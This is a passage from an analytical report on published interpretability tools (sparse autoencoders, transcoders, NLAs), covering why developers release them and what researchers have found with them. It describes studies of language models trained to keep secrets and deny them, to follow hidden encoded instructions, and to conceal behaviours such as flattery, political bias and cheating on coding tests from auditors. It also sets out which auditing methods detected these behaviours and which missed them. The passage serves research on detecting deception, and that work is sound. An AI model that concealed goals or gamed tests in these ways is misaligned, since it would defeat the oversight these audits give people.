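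Alibaba Cloud gave more practical reasons when it announced *Qwen-Scope* in April 2026. It presented the SAEs as tools for developing Qwen models, from preparing training data to choosing tests. For example, a model may occasionally repeat itself without end. This fault is so rare that it seldom appears during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Developers can amplify the features linked to the repetition so that it occurs more often during training and the model learns to avoid it. They can also check whether two benchmarks activate mostly the same features. If so, the benchmarks may be testing the same abilities, in which case running both would waste money.

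Alibaba Cloud comes closest to safety in its examples about toxic text. SAE features can help classify such text from a few labelled samples and show which kinds are missing from a training set. Alibaba Cloud reports that writing new samples to fill those gaps made the training data about 15 times as efficient.

Anthropic released the code for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), along with trained NLAs, to support further development and give other researchers "hands-on experience" with the method. The main results in its announcement, "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", came from tests of Claude models. Outsiders can't repeat those tests, so the closest they can get is trying the method on Gemma or Llama.

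The three reasons lead to different expectations. If Google's reason is right, its suite should lead to safety research that would otherwise have been harder to do. Alibaba's reason could be right even if nobody used *Qwen-Scope* for safety.

### What developers get in return

Developers benefit most clearly when outsiders do research on their models. McDougall and colleagues list 22 open problems they would like others to work on, including how Gemma 3 4B does addition, why jailbreaks succeed, what fine-tuning changes inside a model, and whether SAEs can help find new jailbreaks. Outsiders who study these problems with Gemma Scope 2 are researching Google's models without being paid by Google, and some of their findings may also apply to Gemini. Researchers who test NLAs on other companies' models may also help Anthropic, by finding faults or improvements that it can learn from when using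 NLAs on Claude.

Releases may also help with recruitment. Google DeepMind told researchers that ARENA, a course that trains people for technical AI safety work, would update its material to use the new suite, so its students would learn interpretability on Google's models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists research mentoring schemes at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Members of Anthropic's scheme built *circuit-tracer*, so employers can also use a public tool to judge what a newcomer can do. None of the developers gives recruitment as a reason for publishing, so the link is an inference.

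The evidence that developers publish these tools to encourage adoption of their models is strongest for Qwen. Alibaba Cloud sells access to Qwen models on its website, and it announced the suite there on a page that also advertises the models. A software developer who can find and suppress a fault in Qwen has one more reason to build on it. Google also introduced its first suite to developers in a product announcement, *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, which presents the releases as part of a commitment to responsible AI. Goodfire's SAEs for Llama came from its steering interface, Ember, so publishing them also let developers sample what the company could offer.

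A reputation for safety could be worth more than any of these benefits, since AI companies need the trust of regulators, customers and potential hires. Publishing artifacts may increase that trust whether or not it should.

### When is a release a signal?

Signalling theory studies when an action should change what others believe about whoever takes it. *Signaling*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, quotes a definition by the blogger Yvain, in which parties who may not trust each other can convey information through an action that is "more likely or less costly if the information is true".

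As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that observers can't tell careful firms from careless ones, and that being thought careful is worth 10 to either kind. If publishing costs a careful firm 6 and a careless firm 14, only the careful firm gains by it. Observers can then conclude that a firm that publishes is careful. If it costs both firms 6, both will publish and observers learn nothing. The signal separates the two kinds of firm when

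cost to a careful firm < value of being thought careful < cost to a careless firm

So a high cost is not enough, because it has to be higher for the careless firm.

Publishing usually makes it more likely, but not certain, that a firm is careful. Suppose half of all firms are careful, and that 80 per cent of careful firms publish but only 20 per cent of careless ones do. The probability that a firm that publishes is careful is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80 per cent. If 60 per cent of careless firms publish, it drops to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or about 57 per cent, which is not much higher than the 50 per cent for all firms.

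Publishing interpretability tools might cost a careless firm more than a careful one. A careful firm may already have built the tools for its own audits and only need to prepare them for release, while a careless firm would have to hire a team and start from nothing. But *Qwen-Scope* suggests that a firm can want the same tools to improve its products. Having them therefore shows that a firm is interested in how models work, but not necessarily that it cares about their risks.

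The other reason is that these tools let outsiders look inside a firm's model, which is riskier for a firm with something to hide. This applies only weakly to open-weight models, because the weights are already public and outsiders can train their own SAEs. It doesn't apply at all to a closed flagship model, so if Google were careless with Gemini, outsiders couldn't discover it by using Gemma Scope 2.

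Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) apply this reasoning to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers political, reputational or financial harm if it backs down or fails to keep its word. They distinguish four ways a signal can be costly, and the table adds what each would mean for interpretability artifacts.

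| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example from CSET | Equivalent for artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | A commitment to test and evaluate models | A promise to publish tools with every new open model |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no way to recover the money | Large investments in testing facilities | Computing and staff time spent on training a suite |
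| Instalment costs | Later, over a period | Sustained verification of AI systems | Maintaining the tools and extending them to later models |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later actions can offset the cost | Investment in more interpretable models | Training costs that outside research or new customers later repay |

Gemma Scope 2 involved sunk costs, but Google made no promise to release a similar suite for later models, so it would break no commitment if Gemma 4 never got one. Under the brief's definition, which requires a penalty for backing down, the release is at best a weak signal. The reducible costs weaken it further, because even a careless firm has more reason to publish a suite when it can recover more of the cost. A large outlay may also reflect a company's wealth more than its care, since an amount that would ruin a university laboratory is minor for Google.

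Another consideration, from *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), is how hard it is to send a signal without performing the action behind it. Anyone can load a published dictionary and measure how accurately it reconstructs activations, so a developer can't easily pass off a worthless one as good. A developer can much more easily benefit from the belief that a company that publishes tools for its open models also takes care with its closed ones, whether or not it does.

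### Safetywashing

Undeserved credit of this kind is usually called safetywashing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for presenting improvements in a model's general capabilities as progress on safety. To look for it in benchmarks, they combined the scores of 26 chat models on standard capability tests into one capability score per model. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

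For MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers suit human preferences, the correlation was 78.7 per cent, higher than the average of 67.5 per cent between the capability tests themselves. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a better MT-Bench score and advertise the score as an advance in alignment. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for many other safety benchmarks too, and argue that safety research should aim at improvements that ordinary progress in capabilities wouldn't bring.

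Their figures don't cover SAEs, which aren't benchmarks, but their standard still applies. An artifact counts as a contribution to safety if it helps safety more than it helps everything else. The uses that Alibaba Cloud describes mostly improve a model's quality or reduce the cost of building it. Alibaba Cloud presents them that way itself, so this isn't safetywashing. Google calls a similar set of tools a contribution to safety, but people could use its SAEs to do what Alibaba Cloud suggests, so the accuracy of that description depends on the research that results.

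A different problem arises when a developer's tools for an open model earn it credit for a closed one. A suite could be excellent for safety research on Gemma, and so pass the test that Ren and colleagues propose, but still give people a false impression of how much outsiders know about Gemini.

### Google's release as a test case

Parts of the Gemma Scope 2 announcement look like publicity. The interpretability team supported its claim that this was the largest such release by citing the number of parameters trained and the 110 petabytes of data stored. These figures show how much work went into the suite, but not how useful it is. The team also mentioned C2S Scale, a 27-billion-parameter model that had helped discover a potential route to treating cancer, but acknowledged that it had not trained the tools on that model.

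At least one news report misidentified the model that Gemma Scope 2 interprets. InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* opens by describing the suite as a way to interpret Gemini 3, then Google's flagship, though it later names Gemma 3 correctly. It also says that Anthropic and OpenAI have released similar "AI microscopes" for their own models, but Anthropic has published none for Claude. A reader could easily conclude that outsiders can inspect the most advanced commercial systems.

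Google's announcement names Gemma 3, so Google didn't cause this error. *Making LLMs Explainable*, an article about the first suite from the education company DeepLearning.AI, correctly identifies the models as Gemma 2. Two articles are too few to show how common the confusion is.

Google has, however, been less open about Gemini than about Gemma, so judging the company by Gemma alone would give too favourable a view. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Google was significantly late in releasing the technical report and model card (a document describing a model and its tests) for Gemini 2.5. The delay led British lawmakers to question the company about its public commitments to release these documents.

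Other evidence is harder to explain as publicity. A much smaller suite with a good online demonstration might have earned similar headlines. Google also supplied transcoders with and without skip connections and, for some settings, several versions that differ only in their random seed. Researchers can use these versions to check whether the same features appear every time, but few journalists or customers would notice if they were missing.

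In their technical report, McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, and that SAEs miss some features altogether. They encourage others to compare SAEs with simpler methods and to test claims about interpretable features.

Google DeepMind's post for researchers says in its opening summary that SAE research had become a lower priority. A company interested only in its image would have little reason to admit that it had become less enthusiastic about what it was giving away. However, the announcement for the general public on Google DeepMind's own website leaves out the change of priorities and calls the release the largest ever, a claim the post for researchers doesn't make.

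Taken together, this suggests that the wish for publicity influenced how Google presented the suite more than what it put in it.

### Do scorecards reward these releases?

Developers get little credit for interpretability artifacts in two of the best-known public rankings of AI companies, which suggests that reputation may not be their main motive for publishing them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering topics such as training data, energy use, risk evaluations and the number of users. None of the indicators concerns interpretability tools. The closest are whether a company publishes a model's weights and whether it releases code for training and running the model. The index also assesses each company's flagship model, so a suite of interpretability tools for Gemma would not raise Google's score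 even if such an indicator existed.

Wan and colleagues found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to about 40. The five companies they scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Google and Anthropic, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little incentive to reach the top. If so, a company is unlikely to train thousands of SAEs to improve its standing in the index.

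The *AI Safety Index* comes closer to giving developers credit for publishing tools. One of its 37 indicators counts publications on technical safety research, which can include weights, tools and code. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies almost always publish these as part of a paper. A suite of 2,000 SAEs released with a paper would therefore add no more to the count than a short paper alone. By the end of May 2026, the count was 46 for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind and 4 for Alibaba Cloud.

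A separate indicator covers support for outside safety research, which Google says is the purpose of its suites. The entry for Google DeepMind lists a mentoring scheme, a research fund of $5 million to $15 million a year and possible access to models for those it funds, but does not mention Gemma Scope. The entry for Alibaba Cloud says that Qwen's open weights give researchers deep access in practice, but does not mention *Qwen-Scope*.

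Both indicators belong to the existential safety section of the index, where Google DeepMind got a D and Alibaba Cloud an F. The panel's members decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, so a grade can't be traced to any one item. Some of them were sceptical of interpretability in general because "detection is not prevention", and the index advises Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as interpretability. Even a prominent mention of an artifact release might not raise a grade much with such graders.

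Grades in the index reach the public. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, said that Anthropic had scored highest. If the index explicitly rewarded publishing artifacts, companies would therefore have a reason to publish them to improve their grade, but this could backfire. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* notes that perverse incentives can change what a signal means, and a reward for the number or size of dictionaries would encourage developers to train large ones that nobody needs.

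### What remains unknown about motive

Google may still have been motivated by reputation, even though scorecards gave it little credit. It may have hoped for more credit than it got, or cared more about its standing among researchers than with the public. The duplicate SAEs and the frank technical report would appeal to researchers in particular.

The researchers who trained Google's SAEs, the managers who approved the computing budget and the people who edited the announcement may have had different reasons for supporting the release, so it is also misleading to attribute a single motive to the company. A published report can show what Google chose to release, but not the discussions that led to the choice.

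A more ordinary possibility is that the release reflects priorities from earlier in the year. The technical report is dated September 2025, three months before the announcement. By then McDougall and colleagues were already less excited about research into new kinds of SAE. Much of the training may have been complete when the team's interests changed, and publishing finished work takes far less effort than starting such work.

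The apparent lack of an official suite for Gemma 4 also doesn't show which of these explanations is right. A team that had lost confidence in SAEs would stop making them, and so would a company that had already got the publicity it wanted. Google's internal records might settle the question. Outsiders could learn something from a public commitment to release tools with every future Gemma model, because Google would then have something to lose by stopping.

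## Who uses them, and what have they found?

Most documented users of interpretability artifacts are researchers at universities, on fellowships or at other AI companies. They have used the artifacts to find features that indicate whether a model recognises a name, to recover words that models had learned to hide, and to trace how small models reach an answer. The artifacts saved them a lot of work, but in several of the best-known studies, a method that needed no published artifact did as well or better.

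### How many people use them?

Usage is hard to measure. Hugging Face counts downloads, but a script can download the same files many times, and a single download can serve a whole laboratory. The size of a collection shows only how much is available. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) invited visitors to Neuronpedia to browse more than 64 million features from Gemma Scope 2. Nearly six weeks after Google's announcement, the site was still uploading labels for some of the models.

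The number of attribution graphs is more informative, because someone has to enter a prompt to produce one. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Neuronpedia had more than 7,000 by August 2025, about two months after the site announced the tool. A few enthusiasts may have made many of them.

Similarweb (2026), a company that estimates web traffic, ranked Neuronpedia about 1,165,000th among websites worldwide in April 2026 and estimated that the average visit lasted 49 seconds. Such estimates are rough for small sites and may miss people who query the site through code, but they suggest that the audience is specialist and that many visitors only glance at a page.

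Some users also contribute. Before it turned to SAEs, Neuronpedia ran a game in which players submitted more than 10,000 explanations of neurons, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In July 2026, Neuronpedia thanked four volunteers besides Chanin for recent work on SAELens. That was much more help than the library usually gets, so a lot of research depends on software that few people maintain.

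Teaching material brings in newcomers. Google DeepMind expected the ARENA course to adopt its second suite, and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire host a two-part video series, *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced the series and a fellowship under Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Applicants needed no research experience. The tools described in Neuronpedia's *Introduction* are free and don't require users to own a graphics processor.

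Research papers are the clearest evidence of who uses these tools. Javier Ferrando, at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, used Gemma Scope to study hallucination. Bartosz Cywiński, at the Warsaw University of Technology, and Emil Ryd, at Oxford, studied secrets kept by models. All three did the work through MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors.

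Their co-authors included Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who had helped to build Gemma Scope. Both also worked on concept ablation fine-tuning, the third line of safety research that Google credits to the suite. This work is therefore weak evidence of demand from people with no connection to Google. Some of the researchers could have used the SAEs without a public release, although their university colleagues probably could not have.

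Other papers that reuse the tools come from researchers less closely connected to the people who made them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) starts from finished attribution graphs and automatically groups their features, which researchers otherwise do by hand. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies transcoders to Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Once the transcoders are available, computing a graph takes a few seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the largest.

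Published artifacts don't always meet researchers' needs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 4B combines images and text, using transcoders that its authors trained on data they selected. The paper appeared two months after Google released transcoders for the same model, so the work may have begun before they were available.

Product developers' use of these tools is less well documented, because they have little reason to publish what they try. The best-documented example is the Qwen Team, which made the SAEs it used.

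### Does the model recognise the name?

Language models often invent facts about people or films they have no information on. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that indicate whether a model recognises a name. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

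They then ran the names through Gemma Scope's SAEs at every layer and gave each feature a score:

separation score = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

To find features for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They wanted features that worked for every kind of name, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four categories. For example, a feature that scored 0.9 on players but 0.1 on songs would rank below one that scored 0.5 on all four. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens.

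The best features came from the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the features for unknown names were active more often on these songs.

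Steering showed that the features affect behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. As a baseline, they steered the model with ten randomly chosen features at the same strength. Amplifying the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. The second test is more convincing because the steering was very strong, with an added vector about twice the size of the activation.

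Inducing hallucination was harder. Amplifying the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, though in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. When Ferrando and colleagues repeated the work in Gemma 2 9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B with the OpenMOSS dictionaries, the effects on refusal were weaker. Amplifying the unknown-name feature is not a reliable fix for hallucination, because it also made the model refuse to answer a question about a famous player.

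Another of their results relied on an outsider's SAE. They wanted a feature that would show, before a chat model answered, whether its answer was likely to be wrong. Gemma Scope had no SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so they used one that Joseph Bloom had trained for a chat model from the first Gemma generation. The best feature had an AUROC of 73.2, which means that, given one wrong answer and one right answer, it would pick out the wrong one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

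The published SAEs made this study much easier, and perhaps possible. They supplied thousands of candidate directions at every layer, from which Ferrando and colleagues could choose one that worked across all four categories. Training so many SAEs would have been a large task for a fellowship project. But the study doesn't show that finding the effect required an SAE. A researcher with lists of known and unknown names can also compute a direction from the average difference between their activations.

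### Recovering a secret

A model that conceals what it knows is harder to check. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built a simple version of this problem from the party game Taboo. They trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each with a different secret word, to give hints about the word without ever saying it. The word never appeared in the copy's training data, so the model had to infer it from example hints. The copies also learned not to confirm the word, even if a player guessed it.

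To recover the word, they recorded activations at layer 32 while a model gave hints, and ran them through a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features. They took the features with the highest average activity and matched each to a word. For example, in the model whose secret word was "smile", a feature for smiling was strongly active on many tokens of a reply that never used the word.

They compared this with several other methods. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret word is", and letting the model continue. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an activation from the middle of the network, to show which words the model ranks as most likely at that point. The table gives the share of secret words that each method found in at least one of ten attempts.

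| Method | Reads activations? | Uses the published SAE? | Words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | No | No | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | No | No | 17.5% |
| Prefilling before the game | No | No | 15% |
| Prefilling after three turns | No | No | 70% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | No | No | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | Yes | No | 35% |
| SAE, one guess per attempt | Yes | Yes | 35% |
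| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | Yes | No | 75% |
| SAE, five guesses per attempt | Yes | Yes | 55% |

The SAE did far better than direct questions, but the logit lens, which needs only the model's own weights, matched or beat it. Guessing from the hints worked best. Cywiński and colleagues give that result less weight because a model hiding a harmful goal wouldn't give hints about it. They also note that the logit lens suits single-word secrets, and suggest that SAEs may adapt better to more complicated ones.

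Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested this on two more kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One model behaved as though it knew whether its user was male or female, but denied knowing. Another followed an instruction hidden in an encoded string and refused to reveal the instruction. They based the models on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B because both had public SAEs, which shows that published tools can influence what people study.

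A smaller language model acted as auditor and had to guess the secret, with or without help from each method. For the SAEs, Cywiński and colleagues ranked features by a score that discounts those active on everything:

score = average activity × log(1/d)

Here d is how often the feature is active in ordinary text. A feature active half the time has its activity multiplied by about 0.7, and one active a thousandth of the time by about 6.9.

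On ordinary prompts, information from the SAEs and the logit lens improved the auditor's guesses in most cases. The same information from the original model, which hadn't been trained on the secrets, usually didn't help, so the improvement came from information about the secrets rather than from having more text to read. The auditor did better with lists of related words than with feature descriptions, which tended to be broader and varied in quality.

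When the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefilling worked best, succeeding more than 90 per cent of the time on the gender and encoded-instruction models. The SAEs helped less with direct questions, probably because a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret internally. Almost nothing worked on the Taboo models in this test.

The 35 and 55 per cent scores in the first paper may be too high, because its 20 models were trained only on the game. According to a footnote in the second paper, Cywiński and colleagues had a similar problem in a draft, where they trained the Taboo and gender models only on examples related to the models' secrets. This biased the activations towards those secrets and made the Taboo words unrealistically easy to read. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat.

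Later work on the Taboo models did not use the published SAE. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a small dictionary of regions of activation space, built from 500 game transcripts using activations from only two formatting tokens at the start of each reply. Regions that contain activations from the trained model but none from the original are candidates for the secret. In 17 of 21 models, the secret word was among the four tokens closest to at least one candidate region, and in 12 it was the closest.

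That result isn't directly comparable with the 55 per cent, because the procedures differ and a model could have several candidate regions. But it shows that a researcher can recover most of these words with a dictionary made for the purpose. In this line of work, the secret-keeping models have been at least as useful as the SAEs, because other researchers can test new methods on them.

### Auditing Llama 3.3 70B

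The largest test of a published SAE as a safety tool used Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or arguing against AI regulation. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model.

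The agent could always chat with the model, and in some runs it also had one extra tool. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of model and tool 16 times. At the end of each run the agent made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the model and listed the 50 most active features at each token. Another language model filtered out tokens whose features had no common theme.

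The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone. The best tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent by having a second model write many varied prompts. None of these tools used activations. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) helped little with any type of model.

The SAE clearly helped in one case, a version of Llama with a bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 with the SAE, because features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. But it succeeded in 15 runs with either of two prompt-writing tools, and in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

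In another case, a model had learned to cheat at programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The SAE turned up a good lead, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent followed up with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

Sheshadri and colleagues think this gap between good evidence and correct conclusions may narrow as agents improve, so a stronger one might get more from the same SAE. They also trained each behaviour into its model by narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than a problem that arises on its own. Goodfire's SAE was not necessary for this audit, though. The three tools that worked best needed control over the text the model had to continue, such as the opening words of its reply, but no access to its activations.

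### Replications on small models

Transcoders are harder to do without, because this kind of attribution graph needs an interpretable replacement for the MLPs. The first version of *circuit-tracer* used Google's transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, so its developers could trace that model without training their own.

In a study by Lindsey and colleagues, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research repeated Anthropic's work on Claude with small open models. Their graphs reproduced many of the original findings and generally made sense, although some parts remained unexplained. The small models' behaviours were often less interesting than those of Claude 3.5 Haiku because the models were weaker.

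When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma 2 2B activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". The graph also showed shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. Lin reports that when researchers suppressed the Texas features, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York, and that when they suppressed the features for "capital", it answered "Texas". Both changes fit the steps in the graph.

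A small Llama model had features that tracked where a clause ends. It used them on fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" could be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause. Changing the features changed how the model continued the sentence.

Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. It found a set of rough rules, including a feature for larger numbers that appeared whatever the starting year. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless for the task. The findings differed somewhat from those of an earlier study of the same behaviour, probably in part because the transcoders favour narrow features.

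Four teams split the work of building and testing 11 types of transcoder, more than one team could easily have managed. Cross-layer transcoders generally gave the best copies of the original model. In GPT-2, skip transcoders reproduced MLP outputs more accurately than ordinary ones but didn't give better copies of the whole model. They seemed to have some advantage on a small Llama model. Reconstruction error alone is therefore not enough for choosing between published transcoders for tracing.

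The natural language autoencoder (NLA) has been replicated less completely. Anthropic's researchers had used one to change a rhyme that a model was planning. A volunteer, Andy Xu, trained an NLA for a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia, which put it online in July 2026, found it surprisingly usable for simple concepts but couldn't reproduce planning in poetry, and invited readers to try.

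The failure may be due to the model rather than the NLA. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* links planning to model size, so a 1.5-billion-parameter model may have had little planning to find. Testing the same prompts with Anthropic's published NLA for Gemma 3 27B would help distinguish the two explanations. This is a good use for a published NLA, since few volunteers could afford to train one for a model that large.

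### Training and testing models

Developers can also use features while they train a model. Google credits Gemma Scope with helping to train safer models, referring to concept ablation fine-tuning, a method that Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. A model can learn more from fine-tuning than its trainers intend. The method removes directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning, so that the model learns the new task without relying on them. These directions can come from an SAE or any other source.

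*Qwen-Scope* gives the most detailed account of what a developer can do with SAEs. Its experiments are evidence that the tools can be useful, but not that publishing them was necessary, because the Qwen Team would have had the SAEs without publishing them.

In one experiment, the Qwen Team tried to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The team looked for safety-related features that existing training examples never activated. It then had language models write new requests and answers to match the descriptions of those features, and kept only the examples that activated them. The new examples covered 99.74 per cent of the target features.

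The table shows how the model behaved after training on different sets of safety examples, each combined with the same general instruction data. Figures are percentages.

| Safety examples | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 existing | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 written without guidance | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
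| 4,000 existing, 4,000 guided by features | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |

Guidance from the SAE raised accuracy from 72.00 to 77.75 per cent, but only because the model refused fewer harmless requests. Accuracy here is the average of two rates, the share of harmless requests that the model answers and the share of attacks that fail. With guidance, the share of harmless requests answered rose from 64.0 to 79.5 per cent, while the share of attacks that failed dropped from 80.0 to 76.0 per cent, so the guided model was slightly easier to attack on this test.

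Alibaba Cloud says the method makes training data about 15 times as efficient. That figure seems to come from the last two rows, since 120,000 is 15 times 8,000. But accuracy didn't rise steadily with the amount of data. With 40,000 existing examples it was 70.25 per cent, lower than with 8,000, so the saving depends heavily on which results one compares. The Qwen Team also didn't test a simpler kind of guidance, such as sorting the existing examples by topic and writing more for the topics with the fewest.

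A second experiment dealt with answers that slip into the wrong language. The Qwen Team found that a feature for Chinese grows stronger over the tokens before a model switches to Chinese. They added a term to the training loss that penalises this:

total loss = usual loss + λ × max(0, f − a)

Here f is the feature's score before the sparsity rule applies, a is its normal average in the language of the text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice the term adds up the excess across several features.

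Using the SAE cut unwanted switches to Chinese by 72 per cent in Qwen3-1.7B and 31 per cent in Qwen3-8B, compared with 35 and 27 per cent for a plain penalty used as a baseline. The SAE therefore had a clear advantage in the smaller model but little in the larger one. Switching was also rare to begin with. In 10,000 answers, the larger model would switch about 96 times after normal training, 70 times with the plain penalty and 66 times with the SAE.

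The Qwen Team reports that the models kept their general abilities, which is broadly right, though some scores rose and others fell. In a smaller training run, the larger model scored 2.4 points higher on a programming test and 2.9 points lower on a common-sense test than it did with normal fine-tuning.

SAEs can also classify text without a separately trained classifier. For each of 13 languages, the Qwen Team picked a few features that were active more often on toxic texts than on clean ones. A new text counted as toxic if any of these features was active anywhere in it. On English, the best version scored above 0.90 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed toxic texts and false alarms. A tenth of the labelled examples was enough for about 99 per cent of the full performance.

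Features chosen using English texts also worked well for Russian and French, but much less well for Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. The results don't include an ordinary classifier trained on the same examples, so they don't show whether the SAE improves accuracy. The SAE's main demonstrated advantage is that a person can see which feature led to each decision.

The Qwen Team also used features to compare benchmarks. A benchmark is redundant if a small part of it ranks models in the same order as the whole. Measuring this normally means running many models, but the team estimated it from how quickly the questions stop activating new features. Across 17 benchmarks, the estimate had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the measured redundancy. The competition problems in MATH activated 63 per cent of the features that the school-level problems in GSM8K did, while GSM8K activated only 10 per cent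 of MATH's. The team concludes that a developer who already uses MATH could drop GSM8K with little loss.

Before the repetition experiment, the Qwen Team tried to steer models towards good answers for reinforcement learning, but steering couldn't produce correct reasoning and sometimes made the text less fluent. They then used steering to produce bad answers, where poor fluency does no harm. In each group of answers to a question, they steered one towards endless repetition, as an example for the model to avoid.

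Repetition fell to a very low level in all three models tested, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. Compared with the models before reinforcement learning, multilingual maths scores rose by 2.3 to 5.8 points, but instruction-following scores fell by 0.7 to 2.1 points. On the smallest model, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the instruction-following score slightly more.

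The Qwen Team suppressed the features for Chinese directly, but chose not to do this with the repetition features. Those features are also active when a model repeats something for a good reason, such as copying out the options in a multiple-choice question. A developer could make repetitive answers without an SAE, for example by copying a sentence until the answer reaches its maximum length. Steered answers may resemble the model's real failures more closely, but the experiment compared using them only with ordinary training, so it doesn't show whether that resemblance matters.

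## How far can the published artifacts be trusted?

Published dictionaries are a reasonable source of leads about a model, but a feature and its label don't establish what the model is doing. Dictionaries leave out part of every activation, divide concepts in unexpected ways and change from one training run to the next. On practical tasks they have often performed worse than simpler methods, including in most of the tests on secret words and hidden behaviours. Some of the teams that built dictionaries have since turned to other work, so it is uncertain how long a published suite will stay useful.

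### Faults in the dictionaries

An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a JumpReLU SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. With about 160 features active per token, it captured 85 per cent of the variation in the activations. Anyone who looks only at the features will miss whatever the model stores in the other 15 per cent.

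Steering can work around an SAE's incomplete reconstruction. In the demo that accompanied Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company calculated what its SAE had failed to reconstruct and added it back unchanged, so that steering altered only the chosen feature. This protects the model's output from the SAE's errors, but doesn't reveal what the missing part contains.

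Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one feature for dogs, where a large one has separate features for terriers, sheepdogs and other breeds. Neither is wrong, but a user who suppresses only the terrier feature will not stop the model from talking about other dogs.

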